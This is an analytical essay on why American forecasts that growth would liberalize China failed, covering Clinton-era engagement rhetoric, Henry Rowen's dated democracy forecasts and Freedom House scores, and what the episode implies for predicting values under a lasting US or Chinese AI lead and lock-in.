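# The failed prediction that growth would liberalize China, and what it implies for AI lock-in

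## The prediction about China and the question it raises about AI

For roughly two decades after the Cold War, American governments of both parties chose to trade and work with China instead of isolating it, a policy called engagement. Many of the officials and scholars who supported engagement also predicted that trade and growth would give China a large, educated middle class that would want a say in government. The Chinese Communist Party, in power since 1949, would then have to allow more freedom and, in bolder versions of the prediction, eventually face real elections.

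The reasoning came from modernization theory, which holds that economic development, with the education and urban life it brings, makes democracy more likely to arise or last. President Bill Clinton drew on it in 2000 when arguing for more open trade, and the economist Henry Rowen named 2015 as the year China would become a democracy. China's economy did better by many measures than American policymakers of the 1990s had expected, according to *After WTO Accession*, a teaching resource from the Council on Foreign Relations. But China is still a one-party state, and the party controls political life more tightly than it did twenty years ago.

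### China since 1978

Growth accelerated after December 1978, when Deng Xiaoping, who had won the power struggle after Mao Zedong's death, began to loosen central planning. Farm families got their own plots to work and could sell what they grew beyond a quota. Foreign firms could invest in special zones on the coast, and private businesses returned, tiny at first.

By the spring of 1989, income per person, adjusted for inflation, had more than doubled. Prices were also climbing, and officials were getting rich. Students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing to demand a freer press and talks with the leadership. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law and lost his job. On the night of June 3, the army shot its way into the centre of the city, killing at least several hundred people. Growth per person fell below 3 percent in 1989 and 1990. It reached almost 13 percent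 in 1992, the year Deng toured the south to rally officials behind more market reform.

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, in December 2001. Its economy grew by roughly 10 percent a year through the 2000s and passed Japan's in 2010. According to CFR Education, the share of Chinese people in extreme poverty fell from 83 percent in 1990 to under 1 percent in 2018. Analysts at first saw hopeful signs that the political system was opening too. Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012, and under him the authorities cracked down on dissent, expanded surveillance and detained Uyghur Muslims en masse in the western region of Xinjiang. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency.

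The table gives output per person, a rough stand-in for income, at each of these points. The current-dollar column comes from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. The last column comes from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*, which is adjusted for inflation and appears to use 2015 dollars.

| Year | Event | Current dollars | Inflation-adjusted dollars |
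|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Reforms begin | 157 | 386 |
| 1989 | Tiananmen | 311 | 896 |
| 2001 | Entry to the WTO | 1,065 | 2,406 |
| 2012 | Xi becomes party leader | 6,405 | 6,723 |
| 2024 | | 13,293 | 13,122 |
| 2025 | Latest figure | 13,862 | |

The 2025 figure and a small revision to the 2024 figure come from FRED's July 2026 update. The prediction did not fail for lack of growth. China's GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rose 34-fold between 1978 and 2024. About half of that gain, measured in dollars, came after 2012, while political control was tightening.

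### What kind of freedom?

People who talk about China "liberalizing" can mean at least three things, and the record differs for each.

Social liberalization means people gain more choice in work, movement, consumption and private life, whether or not the political system changes. China has had a great deal of it. In the early 1980s the state still assigned most city workers a job, which usually came with housing. Until 2003 couples needed a letter from their employers to marry. Graduates today look for work on the open market, rent or buy a home, and can usually holiday abroad. Limits remain, above all the household registration system, which makes it hard for rural migrants to get schooling and other services in the big cities.

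Political liberalization means that a government allows more freedom of speech, association and the press, and accepts more legal limits on its own power, short of holding competitive elections. China had some of this for a while. In 2003 a Guangzhou newspaper reported that a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, had died after a beating in a detention centre. Legal scholars petitioned the national legislature, and within months the government abolished the detention system that had held Sun. But in July 2015, the police rounded up or questioned about 300 lawyers and legal activists similar to those who had petitioned in 2003.

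Democratization is the change to a system in which rulers can lose power in free and fair elections, and it has not happened in China. Villagers have elected local committees since the late 1980s, but each committee ranks below the village's Communist Party branch, and Chinese voters have never been able to remove the national leadership.

A forecaster who in 1995 expected only that private life would become freer was right. Forecasts of a bolder press and busier courts looked right for perhaps a decade, and the forecast about elections failed outright.

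### Whose values?

A regime's values are the aims that its government acts on. They may be the aims of the leader, the wider elite, the people who wrote the rules or the public, and these can differ. Article 35 of the Chinese constitution promises freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly, but the police arrest people who try to exercise these freedoms. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) points out that Chinese regulations also require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". What counts as a socialist value, however, depends largely on who leads the party. In 1989 the general secretary, the party elders and the crowds in Beijing wanted different things, and the elders prevailed because they controlled the army. In America too, the Fourteenth Amendment promised everyone the equal protection of the laws in 1868, but Southern states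 enforced racial segregation by law for most of the following century.

Values can also change while a regime stays in power. Between Mao's last years and the mid-1980s, the same party nearly reversed its economic aims. A correct prediction in 1976 that the party would survive would have revealed little about how it would govern. The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes between the two kinds of persistence in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether events this century could shape the very long run. He thinks how values persist matters much more than whether a particular ruler or regime does.

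### Lock-in

The worry behind that essay is lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the standard definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) By this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if there was "notable uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run" before that moment, and "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities" after it. Values across the whole world are locked in once every powerful actor holds values from a much-reduced set and is very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it.

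MacAskill calls this the best definition available, and part of its appeal is that it allows for continued change. Defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape would exclude rulers who could change course but never will, and defining it as a state that stays the same would exclude a society permanently caught in a cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill's example is the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI that reliably serves its makers' aims. Either country's system of government might then change dramatically over time, but which of the two had won could still matter enormously for the long run. The definition is loose, though, because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty counts as "notable".

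Rulers also don't need permanent control at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years, use that time to make another twenty likely, and use the twenty to arrange forty. The point of no return could pass well before anyone has the technologies that might make a set of values permanent.

Because the definition is about probabilities, anyone who says that a Chinese or an American victory would lock in certain values is making a forecast. MacAskill sets three conditions for the kind of event that interests him: it could easily have gone otherwise, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and those effects change what one should expect the future to be worth. A lasting AI lead might meet the first two conditions and still leave people unable to say how the winner's values would develop. The engagement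 forecast was also a judgment about how values would develop, made over twenty years instead of thousands.

### How an AI lead could last

A durable AI advantage is a lead in AI large and lasting enough that rivals can neither catch up nor force the leader to change course. Technological leads usually fade because rivals copy them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through one argument, based on economic growth, that an AI lead might not fade.

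Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with eight times the output of another keeps that ratio as long as both grow at the same rate. AGI could change this. If a country can use its output to build more AI and robots, and use their labour to produce more output, its growth rate may keep rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 a year, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3 after 25 years, 6 after 40 and 51 after 49. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can describe at most a limited period of growth.

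Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so a country would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could gain the rest, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70 percent. Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Followers skip the expensive work of discovery, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it took up and improved American training methods for its R1 model. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, against the interests of its own exporters. Davidson adds that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

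Military superiority is the more familiar route, and it could come before an economic lead. A state whose AI could break into a rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them, or track the rival's missile submarines, might be able to disarm that rival or credibly threaten to. But nobody has publicly shown that AI can neutralize a nuclear arsenal, and a government that feared losing its arsenal this way would have strong reason to sabotage the leading state early.

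In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower thousands of times to study when an economic lead lasts. The simulations varied how fast technology spreads, how much AI learns from use and how much income is reinvested in hardware. In about 20 percent of runs, the two converged. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader was a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years, and 96 percent of those extreme cases involved self-reinforcing AI progress. These are shares of simulations and a poor guide to real odds. Sytsma drew the parameter for self-reinforcement evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed it from the start. The more useful finding is that if AI progress does compound in this way, even a three-month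 head start can be enough to produce such a lead, and if it doesn't, a leader rarely gets that far ahead.

The measurable gap between American and Chinese AI is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed American model had first reached 93 days earlier. The true gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller, because companies may already have had stronger unreleased models and the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models. The gap also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the skill most directly relevant to military power, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found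 that the top open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, was half a year or more behind.

Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, doubts that either country will hold a lead big enough to spread its values unchallenged for long, because the race is so close. Drexel compares AI to the atomic bomb, which many of its developers expected to give America an enduring advantage. The American monopoly lasted four years. But the United States has a large lead in hardware, which could make its advantage in AI last longer. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap of months between the two countries' models is good evidence against a durable advantage today, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of the work of improving AI, because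 a few months might then matter far more than they do now.

Suppose, though, that one of the two governments did gain a lasting lead in AI. People forecasting China's future in the 1990s could draw on the histories of dozens of other countries, and they were predicting a familiar process, a poor country getting richer. No government has ever held a lasting lead in AI. Such a government might be easier to predict, since fewer outside pressures could change its course, but only for someone who already knew what its leaders wanted and what their successors would want. If observers misjudged China under ordinary growth, how well could anyone predict what either government would do after gaining such a lead?

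## What American leaders said growth would do to China

American leaders' claims about what growth would do to China varied widely in strength, sometimes within one speech, so how badly they misjudged the country depends on the claim. Some only hoped that trade would make China freer. Others said growth would open up Chinese politics if foreign governments also kept pressing for human rights. The boldest said that political change was inevitable.

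A leader who only hoped that growth would liberalize China made no prediction that could turn out to be false. A prediction that China would liberalize under some condition is false only if the condition was met and China still didn't liberalize. A claim that liberalization was inevitable is false if it never happens, but a leader who gave no date can always say it will happen later.

### Why officials expected trade to change China

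Most of these predictions come from Bill Clinton's presidency. In 1994 he stopped tying China's trade terms to its human rights record, and from then on officials had to explain how more trade could promote freedom.

Their favourite argument was about information. In *Remarks to the Asia Society and the United States-China Education Foundation Board*, Clinton (1997) pointed out that China had gone from 50,000 mobile phones to more than 7 million in a decade, and that 70 percent of its students regularly listened to the Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster. Clinton argued that as ideas spread, people would expect to voice opinions and take part in public life, and the government would find it harder to stop them.

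American leaders also said that trade would loosen the state's hold on daily life. Clinton made this case most fully in March 2000, when Congress was considering permanent normal trade relations, which would let American firms benefit from China's entry to the WTO. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) said that the Chinese state had long been people's "employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny all rolled into one". State workplaces ran the schools, clinics and food shops, which gave the party much of its power. Clinton argued that foreign competition would push people out of state firms faster and leave the government with fewer ways to control them.

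Clinton's example was Shenyang, a northeastern city of failing state factories. The city could not afford a bonus that Beijing had announced for the fiftieth anniversary of communist rule, and a large protest followed. Local leaders then gave some residents a vote in local elections, though the party still chose the candidates. One party official said that giving the masses a say would improve social control. Clinton predicted that the official would sooner or later find that the "genie of freedom" would not go back into the bottle.

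China needed foreign capital to grow. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, argued in *Building a New Consensus on China* (Berger 1997) that competing for that capital would push the country towards predictable legal rules, at least in business.

The last argument was that repression would hurt China's economy. In his October 1997 speech, Clinton noted that China, the world's most populous country, was not yet among the top 15 patent powers. He said that without full freedom to think and question, China would be at "a distinct disadvantage" against open societies in an economy based on ideas. This was a separate prediction, that China would grow more slowly if the party refused to loosen its control.

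### Hopes, conditions and certainties

The officials usually added caveats in prepared remarks. *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (Alastair Iain Johnston, 2019) collects many of their statements. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators in June 1997 that she hoped economic integration would liberalize politics, but that progress would be "gradual, at best" and was "by no means inevitable". That October, Berger told reporters that "commercial diplomacy is not an adequate human rights policy" and that America also had to speak up for people fighting for their rights in China.

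Clinton (1998) made the condition explicit the following June in *Remarks by the President on U.S.-China Relations in the 21st Century*, rejecting the idea that "increased commercial dealings alone will inevitably lead to greater openness and freedom". He said Americans had to "speed history's course" by pressing Beijing to release political prisoners and let people worship as they chose. In *Remarks to the United States Institute of Peace*, Clinton (1999) warned against pretending that the outcome was "foreordained" and acknowledged that China might spend its wealth on its military instead.

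Berger admitted in June 1997, unusually, that many people had already expected China's economic reforms to bring political ones, and that by the late 1980s the political reforms had failed to appear. He also made a forecast with a rough probability, which is rare in this record. On whether China could build a modern economy without giving its people more power and more choice, he said, "Possible, but I doubt it."

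Other statements were closer to hope. A week before his Johns Hopkins speech of March 2000, Clinton asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in twenty years and replied, "Of course we don't" (Clinton 2000, *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*). George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, said in 1999 that economic freedom creates habits of liberty, which create expectations of democracy. As Johnston stresses, Bush added that there were "no guarantees", but he also said that if America traded freely with China, "time is on our side".

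A few statements lacked this caution. In a 1998 book, George H. W. Bush recalled the decision to keep dealing with Beijing after Tiananmen. He wrote that when people have commercial incentives, whether in China or in any other totalitarian system, "the move to democracy becomes inexorable". None of the other statements describes democracy itself as inexorable. James Steinberg's *What Went Wrong?* quotes nearly the same sentence from an article published a year before the book.

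Clinton used similar language about freedom more broadly. In June 1998, eight days after denying that commerce alone would inevitably free China, he told Chinese journalists that the changes under way "inevitably will lead to a more open society with more freedom of expression" (Clinton 1998, *Interview With Chinese Journalists*). In March 2000 he told the Johns Hopkins audience that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform, but also that economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand". In the same speech he compared Chinese attempts to control the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

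These statements can be reconciled if they mean that commerce alone would not free China, but that commerce, American pressure and the needs of an information economy together would. Clinton intended to keep up the pressure and believed the information economy was coming anyway, so on that reading the conditional claim amounted to a forecast that China would open up.

Robert Zoellick, deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, came close to certainty in 2005 when he said, "Closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society." Johnston counts this as a conditional statement because Zoellick went on to tell the Chinese government what it should do to liberalize. That reading is generous, since Zoellick also called closed politics unsustainable, which implies that it will end, though not when or how.

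### The charge that engagement failed

By 2018 leading figures in both American parties were calling engagement a mistake. The Trump administration wrote in its National Security Strategy of December 2017 that earlier policy rested on the belief that supporting China's rise and bringing it into the international order "would liberalize China". Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two Democratic foreign policy specialists, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that supporters of engagement had predicted "inevitable and increasing openness" and that neither diplomacy nor trade had produced it. Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, told Congress that China was "now quite clearly a revisionist power", meaning one that wants to change the existing order. He later made the case at length in his book *Getting China Wrong*.

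Vice President Mike Pence gave the best-known version in October 2018. *Matters of Record* (Thomas 2019) recounts him saying that America had assumed "a free China was inevitable". In the same speech, he also said that earlier administrations had acted "in the hope" that freedom would expand. Pence's first remark accuses America of bad forecasting, but his second could describe a sensible gamble that failed.

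Some critics go further and argue that engagement made political reform less likely. As Steinberg summarizes their case, WTO membership helped China prosper, which let its leaders cite that prosperity as proof that authoritarian rule worked and pay for a stronger military. If they are right, officials were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is a worse error than overestimating its speed.

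Some people raised such doubts at the time. The *New York Times* warned in an editorial on January 30, 1997, against basing a passive policy on Clinton's optimism about China, according to the newsletter Taiwan Communiqué (1997). Critics in Congress were already saying that engagement had failed, since human rights in China were getting worse.

### The case for the defence

Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the critics caricature what officials expected. He says officials expected trade to change Chinese society by giving people more choice and making them want a more responsive government. But he says few counted on the government to respond, which would depend on the party's interests and on outside pressure. In 2000, Robert Kapp, the leading spokesman for the business groups lobbying for permanent trade relations, testified that the law "is not going to create a multi-party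 electoral democracy in Beijing".

Johnston also argues that political change was never the main goal. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China from the Nixon years to the Clinton years, recalled that American policy aimed almost entirely at changing how China behaved abroad. Winston Lord, ambassador in Beijing in the late 1980s, said human rights had not been a dominant issue in his job. In 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which engagement should draw China into international arrangements: security, trade, arms control, the fight against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds more Chinese support for international rules in the first five, but accepts that engagement failed on human rights by Clinton's own standard.

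Neil Thomas, then an analyst at the Paulson Institute, reached a similar view from the national security strategies that Clinton's White House published every year from 1994 to 2000. Promoting democracy was one of three themes in all seven, but those sections dealt mainly with Russia, central and eastern Europe, and smaller countries in Africa and Asia. Thomas found that the goals for China included stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, opening markets and making "progress" on human rights, but not democratization. In the last strategy, the administration called the result of engaging China "not altogether certain". Congress had approved the trade bill by then, so officials had a good opportunity to boast about political change if they expected it.

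CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* presents the March 2000 speech as the clearest statement of Clinton's theory that integration would liberalize China. Thomas suspects that Clinton made the speech more emotional to win over a sceptical Congress. This is plausible, but officials may also have hedged to protect themselves from critics who said they were rewarding a brutal regime.

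The documents are good evidence of priorities but weaker evidence of beliefs, because a government can expect something to happen without making it a goal. An official who thought trade would open China's politics anyway would have had less reason to work toward that. Clinton may have thought this way. In his 2004 memoir, which Thomas also quotes, he says that after meeting President Jiang Zemin in 1997, he thought "the imperatives of modern society" would force China to become more open. Johnston's evidence also covers only the executive branch, so it is no defense of the scholars, journalists and business leaders who made bolder claims.

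Johnston calls the more modest prediction, about society, fairly accurate, citing opinion research showing that young, educated city dwellers and people with foreign contacts tend to hold more liberal and less nationalistic views than other Chinese people. This is some evidence for the prediction, but people who already held liberal views may have been more likely to go abroad or take jobs with foreign firms. The research also compares groups with each other, so it cannot show by itself that the country as a whole became more liberal.

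### The Berlin Wall remark

The hardest case for Johnston is Clinton's answer at a news conference on January 28, 1997. A reporter said the U.S. government's coming human rights report would find no active dissidents left in China, because all of them were in exile or in jail, and asked whether this meant engagement had failed. According to the official transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), Clinton admitted there had been less progress than he had hoped for and asked people to judge China over a longer period. He said that economic change, the impulses of society and information from outside would "increase the sphere of liberty over time". Opponents in China could not hold this back, he said, "just as eventually the Berlin Wall fell", and he added, "I just think it's inevitable."

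Johnston quotes the answer and concedes that Clinton said "inevitable", but argues that he was mainly predicting pressure on the regime from inside the country. Johnston's quotation has "spirit of liberty" where the official transcript has "sphere". Taiwan Communiqué also printed "spirit" within weeks of the news conference. The difference matters because a spirit of liberty can grow in people's minds without any change in the government, whereas a sphere of liberty is the space in which people can act freely, and in a one-party state the government sets its limits.

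The rest of the answer also counts against Johnston. The question was about jailed dissidents, so Clinton was talking about politics. The people in China best placed to hold back liberty were the party's leaders, and Clinton said they could not. The fall of the Berlin Wall also did much more than put pressure on East Germany's communists. They lost power within months, and their state disappeared within a year.

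In Johnston's favour, Clinton was speaking off the cuff, gave no date and did not mention elections. But he also called greater freedom of expression inevitable in the interview of June 1998, and used the same word to link political empowerment to economic innovation in the prepared speech of March 2000. The record supports Johnston on democratization, which Clinton never called inevitable in any of these statements. It does not support the broader claim that officials left open whether China would liberalize politically, because although most of them did so most of the time, the president sometimes did not.

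### China without engagement

To show that the policy was wrong, and not just the forecast, critics need to argue that China would be freer, or America safer, if the United States had taken another course. Johnston complains that they rarely make this argument.

Steinberg has worked through the alternatives in the most detail, though he is not a neutral judge, having served as Clinton's deputy national security adviser and later as Obama's deputy secretary of state. He begins with 1989, when the elder Bush resisted calls for tougher sanctions after Tiananmen, including an end to China's normal tariff terms. Steinberg finds it implausible that harsher punishment would have forced China's leaders to reform. Records of their private discussions indicate that Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues saw political reform as a threat to their survival and would have risked isolation to keep control. They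 also resisted when Clinton later made trade terms depend on human rights, even though Congress had voted in 1991 and 1992 to withdraw those terms, which gave them reason to take the threat seriously.

Sanctions might instead have wrecked the economy and brought the party down over time. Steinberg thinks this slightly more likely, but the United States would have had to close its own market and persuade Japan and Europe to do the same at their own expense. The party had already survived the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, and sanctions could have helped it pose as the nation's defender. Steinberg thinks they would most likely have made China hostile twenty years sooner, and perhaps led it to help North Korea and Iran build nuclear weapons.

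The choice about the WTO in 2000 was narrower than the later argument suggests. Congress could deny China permanent normal trade relations, but if China joined anyway, other countries' exporters would gain better access to its market than American firms had. To block China's entry, the United States would have had to win over allies such as Japan and Germany, which also wanted access to that market. Even if it had succeeded, existing trade would mostly have continued, and American imports from China grew faster in the fifteen years before China joined than in the fifteen years after, though from a much lower base. Holding out for better terms looks more promising. The United States rejected a Chinese offer in April 1999, and China resumed negotiations despite the humiliation. Steinberg accepts that the United States could probably have won somewhat better terms, but doubts that they would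 have saved many factory jobs.

Steinberg thinks the alternatives had the best chance of producing a better result in economics and the worst chance in human rights. He seems right about freedom, because none of the alternatives offers a convincing route to political reform, and a China with less trade and fewer private employers would probably have allowed less personal freedom too.

Whether America would be safer is much less clear. Johnston imagines a China shut out of world markets that is heavily armed, opposed to arms control and undermining its neighbours, and Thomas compares it to a nuclear-armed Iran fifteen times the size. Both say more about how hostile such a China would be than about how strong it would be. A much poorer country could have afforded far fewer ships and missiles. The answer depends on how much the United States could have slowed China's growth, which would have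 required its allies' help, and on how much weight one gives to the hundreds of millions of people who would have stayed poor for longer.

### Which predictions failed

Officials correctly predicted that Chinese society would loosen. But they wrongly expected the state to have less control over politics once it no longer employed and housed most people, and they underestimated how well the party would adapt. Phones and the internet spread at least as quickly as Clinton predicted, yet the party still tightened its control.

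The conditional claim is harder to judge, because the United States may never have met the condition. By Johnston's own account, the United States applied little pressure on human rights. But greater pressure would probably not have made the forecast come true. When Clinton did use trade as a threat, China's human rights record did not improve, and the discussions of 1989 suggest that its leaders would have put up with much more pressure.

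The claims of inevitability have failed so far. More than twenty years after Zoellick called closed politics unsustainable, the party still keeps politics closed, although a defender can reply that this will end eventually. The prediction that repression would hold China back in an economy of ideas has done worse. China now files more patents than any other country, and its AI models are close behind America's. A listener in 1997 would not have expected an unfree China to do this well, though Clinton usually said only that such a China could not reach its "full potential". Nobody can measure that, and a freer China might have grown richer still.

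None of these officials said when China would change. Some scholars did, including Henry Rowen, and their forecasts are much easier to check.

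## Dated forecasts of China's political future and how they turned out

Henry Rowen, a Stanford economist and former assistant secretary of defense, made the clearest dated forecast of China's political future. In his 1996 article "The Short March", he wrote that China would become a democracy around 2015. He also made a version of the forecast that could be checked against the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that classifies countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on their political rights and civil liberties. China was Not Free, and Rowen predicted that it would be at least Partly Free by 2015.

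The version of Rowen's forecast that can be checked was much weaker. In a summary for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he expected China's freedom rating in 2015 to be close to Taiwan's 1984 rating of 33 out of 100 and "on the verge of becoming much higher". Taiwan in 1984 was still under martial law, and its ruling party allowed no other party to compete with it, so China could have earned the same rating with the Communist Party firmly in power.

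### The income rule

Stanford's page on *When will the Chinese people be free?* summarizes the pattern behind Rowen's forecast. Excluding countries that lived mainly on oil, every country with output per person of at least $8,000 was at least Partly Free. The figure is in 1995 dollars at purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Rowen projected China's growth to estimate when the country would approach that level.

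In *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, Rowen (2001) moved his forecast date from 2015 to 2020. By then the rule covered 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 in 1998 dollars. Freedom House rated 28 of them Free and the other three, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore, Partly Free. A colleague had told Rowen that his starting figure for Chinese income was too high, so he cut it to $1,750 for 1990. At 4.5 percent growth a year, income would reach about $6,500 by 2020, or $7,500 in 1998 dollars. Rowen noticed that the date seemed to be slipping by a year every year, but he attributed this to the lower starting figure.

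Rowen then postponed the date in his forecast. In *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007), he predicted that China would just reach Partly Free by 2015 and be Free by 2025. This time he also relied on education, because he expected educated people to want more say in how they were governed.

Rowen considered several reasons he might be wrong. He admitted in 2001 that no strong theory explained why richer countries were freer, but thought the pattern was strong enough without one. Some objected that the Chinese had never known democracy and preferred order, and he replied that the same argument would have been wrong about many new democracies. He had no good answer to the objection that people would go on accepting the party as long as it made them richer. Later in the paper he accepted much of that objection, writing that serious threats to the regime were unlikely while the party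 delivered economic gains, so by his own account the growth that was supposed to bring freedom was also the main thing keeping the party in power.

### China beat the projections

The table compares Rowen's 2007 projections with the results. The growth rates come from FRED's inflation-adjusted series. The income figure is a conversion from World Bank data in Statistics Times' *China GDP per capita* (2026). The number of people with a university-level education comes from the 2020 census, as reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The average for schooling comes from the United Nations Development Programme.

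| | Rowen's projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth per person, 2006–2015 | 7 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Annual growth per person after 2015 | 5 percent | 5.4 percent (to 2024) |
| Income per person in 2015, in 2006 dollars | $10,000 | about $12,000 |
| People with a university-level education, 2020 | more than 100 million | 218 million |
| Average schooling of adults over 25, by 2025 | almost 8 years | about 8 years |

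Rowen's earlier projections were even more cautious. The World Bank now puts Chinese income in 1990 at $991 per person, little more than half of his corrected figure. China made up the difference because income per person grew by about 9 percent a year from 1990 to 2015, twice the rate he assumed in 2001. Adjusted for American consumer prices, the $8,000 threshold was about $12,200 in 2013, when China reached it. By 2024, China's income per person was about 65 percent above the threshold.

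Rowen's forecast failed because the rule did not hold for China. The rule had no exceptions among 31 countries, but that is a small sample. Even if each rich country had a 9 percent chance of being Not Free, independently of the others, there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding no exceptions among 31. The countries were not independent either, since many were neighbours, allies or former colonies of one another, and none had a ruling communist party, as China does.

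### What a score of 9 means

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*, which covers events in 2025, rates China Not Free and gives it 9 points out of 100: −2 out of 40 for political rights and 11 out of 60 for civil liberties.

The scale has 25 questions worth up to 4 points each, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. Analysts can also subtract up to 4 points if a government is deliberately changing a region's ethnic make-up. China got 1 point for its safeguards against corruption and none for the other nine political rights questions. It then lost 3 points for its treatment of minorities in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia, which brought its political rights score to −2.

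Freedom House then converts the two totals into ratings from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). A country is Partly Free if its two ratings average between 3 and 5. China gets a 7 for political rights and a 6 for civil liberties, the same ratings it had when Rowen made his 2007 forecast. If its political rights rating stayed at 7, China would need at least 35 points for civil liberties to become Partly Free, more than three times what it has.

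Freedom House used 134 analysts and 28 advisers for the 2026 edition and accepts that some subjectivity in the scores is unavoidable. The analysts start from the previous year's score and usually change it only when something has happened to justify it, so they may miss a gradual shift. The categories are also broad enough that China's total has fallen from 15 in the 2017 edition to 9 without any change in its status or in either rating.

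A larger problem in measuring liberalization is that only four of the 25 questions, worth 16 points, deal mainly with private life and economic opportunity. The freedom to choose a job and a flat mattered greatly to the Chinese graduates who gained it, but it adds little to China's score. Still, Rowen chose this measure himself and was forecasting political freedoms as well as personal ones, and no reasonable change in the scoring would raise China to Partly Free.

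### Wrong or only early?

Rowen's defenders could say that China will still democratize, but later than he predicted. The best evidence for this is John Chin's *The Longest March* (2018), which repeated Rowen's modelling and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35. *Is democracy in China's future?* (Faruqui 2017), a newspaper column, reports that Chin used data on 140 countries at five-year intervals from 1950 to 2015. The model combined a country's income with its history of democracy or dictatorship and a few social characteristics.

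If Chin is right, Rowen's 2025 date was too early even by the standards of modernization theory, and China's failure to democratize so far is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. But Chin's result does not account for Rowen's missed forecast that China would be Partly Free by 2015, because Chin tested for democracy, which is a much higher bar. Chin also gave separate reasons to expect a very long wait, including the regime's popularity and the lack of any major social group demanding democracy, and he did not predict that China would democratize in the 2030s.

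Rowen expected freedom to grow by stages, with some setbacks, and he pointed to signs that it was already growing. Most of those signs have since got worse, though they should have kept improving if he was wrong only about the timing. He thought village elections would lead to competition at higher levels, but Freedom House reports that officials often keep independent candidates off the ballot or out of office through harassment, fraud or detention. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 19 journalists imprisoned in 1999, a figure Rowen cited, and at least 50 by December 2025.

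Rowen's worst mistake was about information. He wrote in 2001 that a totalitarian regime that seriously adopts market reforms "loses control of the organs of information". In the same paper, he anticipated that Chinese authorities would use artificial intelligence to analyse large volumes of communications and identify who knew whom. He also described the arrest of a man whose website had carried posts about Tiananmen. But he thought businesses' need for privacy would also help ordinary users, and that nobody should assume the users would lose.

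A simpler forecast would have done better. Freedom House found that 71 percent of the countries it rated Not Free in 2005 were still Not Free twenty years later. Someone who knew only that figure would have given China a 29 percent chance of leaving the category. For an event that does not happen, the Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the square of the probability given. A forecast of 29 percent scores 0.08, and a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.64, which is worse. Rowen gave no probability, so his forecast cannot be scored. The comparison is also a little unfair to him, because the 71 percent comes from a period that had barely begun in 2007. He was writing after three decades in which dictatorships had fallen in southern Europe, Latin America, East Asia and the Soviet bloc.

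### Forecasts that the party would fall

Other forecasters expected the party to lose power, some of them much more suddenly. Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in Shanghai, published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001. He argued that China's state banks were insolvent and that foreign competition after WTO entry would ruin its state companies, so the party would fall within ten years. The bad loans were real, but the government moved many of them off the banks' books and gave the banks new money, and rapid growth made the remaining losses easier to bear. At the end of 2011 Chang admitted the mistake and predicted the collapse for 2012 instead, but it did not happen then either.

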